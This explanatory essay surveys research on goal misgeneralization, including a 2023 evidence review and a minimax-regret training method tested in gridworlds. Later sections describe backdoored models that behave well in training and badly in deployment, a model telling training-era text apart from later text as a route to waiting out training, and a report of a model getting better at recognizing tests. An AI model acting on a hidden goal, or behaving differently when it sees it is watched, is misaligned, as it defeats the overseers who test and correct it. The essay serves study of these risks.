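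- The reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. For example, supervisors who hold false beliefs may teach a system to be convincing instead of truthful.
- A system may fix on the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number a supervisor records.
- Some feature of the environment may happen to accompany the reward.

Only the last of these matches the published experiments, and the paper attributes the examples of goal misgeneralization to it. Although the paper is mainly about misalignment, it also uses an existing name for the problem, "observational overfitting", which connects goal misgeneralization to ordinary research on generalization.

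Ngo's group expected training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of these accidental correlations, but not all. For instance, many real tasks require resources, so a system might learn to value acquiring resources even if its rewards were correct. More varied training would not obviously help, because resources are useful in most of the added tasks too.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, gives two conflicting descriptions of goal misgeneralization. In the February 2024 version, the introduction lists it as a way for systems to become misaligned while keeping their capabilities, but the discussion of distributional shift describes it as a failure of capabilities to generalize. The second description sounds more like capability misgeneralization, and a reader who started there would miss what the new term was for.

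The survey can reasonably list goal misgeneralization under both headings because it treats robustness as part of alignment. It names robustness as one of alignment's four aims, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality, and divides the training of aligned systems into learning from feedback and learning under distributional shift.

A textbook chapter on goal misgeneralization from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organization, goes furthest in presenting the concept through distributional shift. It even describes an agent as a probability distribution over actions. It then explains CoinRun with Mikulik's two axes and calls them independent variables, which is a firmer claim than Mikulik's intuitive picture. The chapter also states that an agent whose capabilities fail can't do much damage, but a self-driving car that misses a red light in the snow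 could still hit someone.

The chapter ends by splitting alignment into reward specification and robustness, much like the generalization-focused approach that Shah preferred in 2021. Under this split, the CoinRun agent's wrong goal is a robustness problem.

### Doubts about the evidence in 2023

In October 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* called the evidence for goal misgeneralization "currently weak", while finding strong evidence for specification gaming. It treated goal misgeneralization as a source of misaligned goals and distributional shift as the mechanism behind it. The review concluded that there was good reason to expect wrong goals to appear, because distributional shift is very common and nobody has solved it. But it found examples only in demonstrations, some of which involved crude differences between training and test,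 and it found no case of real-world harm.

One of the three works it cited for examples was "AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal", a 2021 paper by Alex DeGrave and colleagues. Researchers were therefore already applying the new term to older results, much as critics of the name would have predicted. Counting these results as goal misgeneralization makes the evidence look broader, but doesn't strengthen the evidence that systems competently pursue a wrong goal.

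The review also quoted an interview with Victoria Krakovna, who had worked with Shah on the 2022 definition. She thought the examples so far showed only that behavior could generalize in different coherent ways. "We call it goal misgeneralization maybe more as a shorthand," she said, since the system might just be following the wrong heuristic. In her view, researchers would need better tools for looking inside models to diagnose the failure properly.

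The 2022 definition concerns behavior and doesn't require a goal inside the system, so her concession matters less for it than for arguments like those of Ngo and his co-authors. They predict that advanced systems will plan towards goals they represent internally, and an agent that runs past a coin is only weak evidence of that. The review allowed that the difference might not matter in the end, since a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes.

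The review raised a more practical doubt, concluding that systems with very badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to reach users if the wrong goal also ruins their performance. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers, for example, is competent at finding rulers but bad at diagnosing cancer. Developers who test it on more varied pictures will see that it doesn't work and probably won't release it.

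That is a good reason to expect few disasters from rulers. It is less reassuring about other proxies, because developers can catch the failure only if their tests include a situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

Jacob Hilton, whom the researchers also interviewed, discussed the story of an AI that is told to fetch coffee and decides it must first take over the world. He described this as misgeneralization at a very high level of abstraction, which nobody had observed because no system could yet reason at that level. He was fairly persuaded that misgeneralization would continue at higher levels, but much less confident that it would look like the typical stories about AI seeking power. The review left open whether the weak evidence meant the problem was minor or that systems in 2023 were not goal-directed enough to show it.

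### A proxy goal that rare levels expose

Other researchers accepted the concept and tried to prevent the failure. In July 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and five colleagues published *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The five included David Krueger, who had worked on the CoinRun paper.

They define a proxy goal as a reward function that rewards roughly the same behavior as the true one in most training situations, but very different behavior in some new ones. They call each possible situation a level, so each building is a level for the delivery robot. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a chosen amount $C$ below the best possible score on the true goal. A building with its mail room at the end of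 the corridor is non-distinguishing, and one with its mail room by the entrance is distinguishing.

Levels that distinguish the goals make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was zero because the coin was always at the end of the level. Abdel Sadek's group was mainly interested in cases where $\alpha$ is tiny but not zero. In these cases, the training data contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, but it may have almost no effect on training.

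Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the mail and 0 otherwise, and the mail room is at the end of the corridor in 999 of every 1,000 training buildings. A robot that always drives to the end averages 0.999. The best possible robot averages 1, and real training is rarely accurate enough to guarantee that extra 0.001. If the mail room is elsewhere in 90% of the buildings where the robot is later used, the robot that drives to the end averages 0.1.

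The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. Suppose training guarantees only that a policy's average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$. Then at least one policy that meets this guarantee optimizes the proxy perfectly in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true score there. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits such a policy. Whether training produces one depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases, which are deliberately outside the paper's scope.

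### Training against an adversary

The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the policy actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected total reward under the true goal, with later rewards counting for less. During training, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy has the most regret, instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. The policy learns to minimize this worst-case regret, an objective called minimax expected regret.

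Such an adversary would place the robot that drives to the end of the corridor only in buildings where the mail room is somewhere else. The robot's regret would then be 1 instead of 0.001, so it would no longer appear nearly perfect during training.

The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets there. In the paper's basic setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy could act optimally in every level and have no regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that therefore has at most $\varepsilon$ regret in any level or mixture of levels. The bound gets weaker if the policy can see only part of the level.

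Choosing the levels with the lowest scores wouldn't work as well. If one building is locked, every robot scores 0 there, and an adversary looking for low scores could keep choosing it forever. Regret there is zero because no robot could have scored higher, so an adversary looking for regret would choose other buildings.

#### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds modeled on the earlier games. They first used ordinary training, with levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture, to find out how common distinguishing levels had to be for agents to learn the right goal.

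| Game | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still scored well in ordinary levels, and they scored well by the proxy in distinguishing levels. From this, the researchers could tell that the agents had kept their competence.

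The researchers then trained agents with two kinds of adversary. One stores the levels with the highest regret and replays them, but it can only use levels that have already come up at random. The other also makes small changes to its stored levels and keeps the harder versions. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with either adversary learned the right goal when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing.

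To estimate regret, both adversaries need the best possible score in a level. The realistic method uses the highest score the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers gave the adversaries an "oracle" that solved each level exactly. With the oracle, the adversary that edits levels produced highly robust agents in all three games, even when only one underlying level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

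The same adversary failed in Keys and Chests when it had to use the realistic estimate, doing worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one. The adversary takes one as the maximum, so if the agent now opens one chest on average, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is about two. The adversary therefore skips the levels that would correct the agent's goal, so a lack of competence can hide a wrong goal.

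#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can use in training. When the underlying mixture had no distinguishing levels, the adversaries in the main experiments had none to replay and could not create any through their edits. In a separate experiment, the researchers allowed edits that could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, and this prevented goal misgeneralization even with no such levels at the start.

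Designers don't need to know which proxy their system has learned, which is an advance over moving the coin by hand. But they still need a simulator in which the relevant feature, such as the position of the cheese, can change. To protect against a proxy that depends on there being no major war, they would have to include levels with wars.

The designers also need a reward that is correct in those rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods might treat the true goal as uncertain there. This seems the more serious limit for advanced systems, because an adversary that seeks out unusual situations will often pick those where designers have thought least about what they want.

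The paper suggests that the method may improve as AI does, because more capable systems should be better at finding situations that expose a wrong goal. That may be true, but finding these situations more reliably doesn't make the reward more accurate. The experiments used only small gridworlds, with only three to eight training runs per setting, so they don't show that the method would work for a language model.

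### Whether this is distributional shift again

The paper calls its setting a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", which ties the problem to the older concept of distributional shift. The remedy ties them more closely, because it doesn't mention proxies at all. In the second building, the delivery robot that bumps into glass and the one that waits at the end of the corridor both have a regret of 45 − (−100) = 145, so an adversary seeking high regret would send both back there.

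Researchers first promoted this kind of training partly to make capabilities generalize. Abdel Sadek's group shows that it also helps goals generalize, and proves that any policy robust to every possible shift in the set of levels must minimize worst-case regret. The first theorem has a close parallel for competence. If only one training building in 1,000 had glass partitions, a robot that always crashed into them could still score within a thousandth of the best.

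Training a robot to have low regret everywhere teaches it where to go as well as how to get there. This strongly supports the 2016 view that one kind of remedy can address both problems. It also weakens the claim that better general robustness will leave wrong goals unchanged or make them worse, at least when the rewards are reliable and training can reach the right situations.

The concept of goal misgeneralization was still useful, however. The researchers needed a second reward function to define which levels are distinguishing, and they needed the proxy scores to show that their agents were competently doing the wrong thing. They describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning in supervised learning, but emphasize shortcut rewards rather than shortcut policies. The formal treatment therefore returns the remedy to distributional shift but keeps goal misgeneralization as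 a separate diagnosis.

The paper also brought the concept to a general reinforcement learning audience by appearing at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. It assumes that the reward is reliable in rare levels, which is similar to an assumption in supervised-learning research on spurious correlations.

The paper also describes two other attempts at prevention, which differ in how much they depend on the new concept. Starace (2023) gives agents a description of the task in words to try to bias them towards the right goal. Trinh and colleagues (2024) study how an agent can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and decide whether asking an expert is worthwhile. This is the same general precaution as in 2016.

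Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs have turned out to be hard to detect. In tests on goal misgeneralization, sophisticated detection methods did worse than a simple heuristic. One likely reason is that the inputs may hardly look unusual, since a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle looks much like any other. This is a difficulty for the single-problem view, which relies on systems detecting when their inputs are unfamiliar.

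### Other words for language models

Related worries about language models often go by other names. Since 2025, researchers have used "emergent misalignment" for cases in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. As in goal misgeneralization, the model remains competent while unwanted behavior spreads beyond the training data. But the two terms cover different failures. Goal misgeneralization starts from training that rewards what the designers want, whereas in emergent misalignment the training examples themselves show the model doing something harmful, and the harm spreads surprisingly far.

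"Deceptive alignment" has also remained in use. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the date as the signal. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived later safety training. The change of date is a distributional shift, but a trivial one. The models did what the researchers had trained them to do, so their bad behavior was not a failure to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

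Ngo and his co-authors tested whether a model could detect this sort of shift by itself. They asked GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been part of its initial training data, and it classified all of them correctly. When they removed explicit dates, it still used other clues, such as a person having changed jobs. They noted that this tested only whether it could recognize text from outside its initial training data, but a model with a hidden goal would need some such ability to wait for the end of training.

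People writing on AI safety forums often ask whether alignment generalizes as well as capabilities do. One writer argued in 2026 that it doesn't, because a capable system tends to correct its own mistakes but not its own values. For example, a system might learn from skewed data that the answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. When its code fails or its model of a bridge gives absurd results, it has a reason to track down the error. A system might also learn to value seeming nice while making people dependent on it. It may notice this, but nothing in the outside world will show it that the value is a mistake, and it will judge the value by the other things it wants.

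This is probably the best argument for the two-problem view since 2020, although the writer put it in terms of alignment and capabilities. It explains why the two might continue to diverge after training, and it doesn't depend on a proxy goal as clear-cut as reaching the end of a corridor. However, it applies only to systems that can check their own work. A delivery robot with only driving reflexes, for example, would correct neither kind of error.

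The obvious fix is again more varied training. Another forum writer proposed training language models on the rare decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control. A commenter replied that Anthropic seemed to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. The writer agreed that this was bad news. If the commenter was right, the added variety may have partly taught the model to recognize tests, which is much less useful than teaching it how to behave.

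In the same discussion, one participant said they had spent a couple of years asking researchers how to tell which inputs are outside a language model's training distribution, and had not found a good answer. Measuring how unlikely a text is according to the model seemed circular to them, because it only shows that the text is unfamiliar to the model. The CoinRun researchers could easily describe their shift because they had moved the coin. For a model trained on much of the internet, nobody can list what stayed constant in training, so it is often unclear whether a failure is out of distribution, and therefore whether "distributional shift" or "goal misgeneralization" applies.
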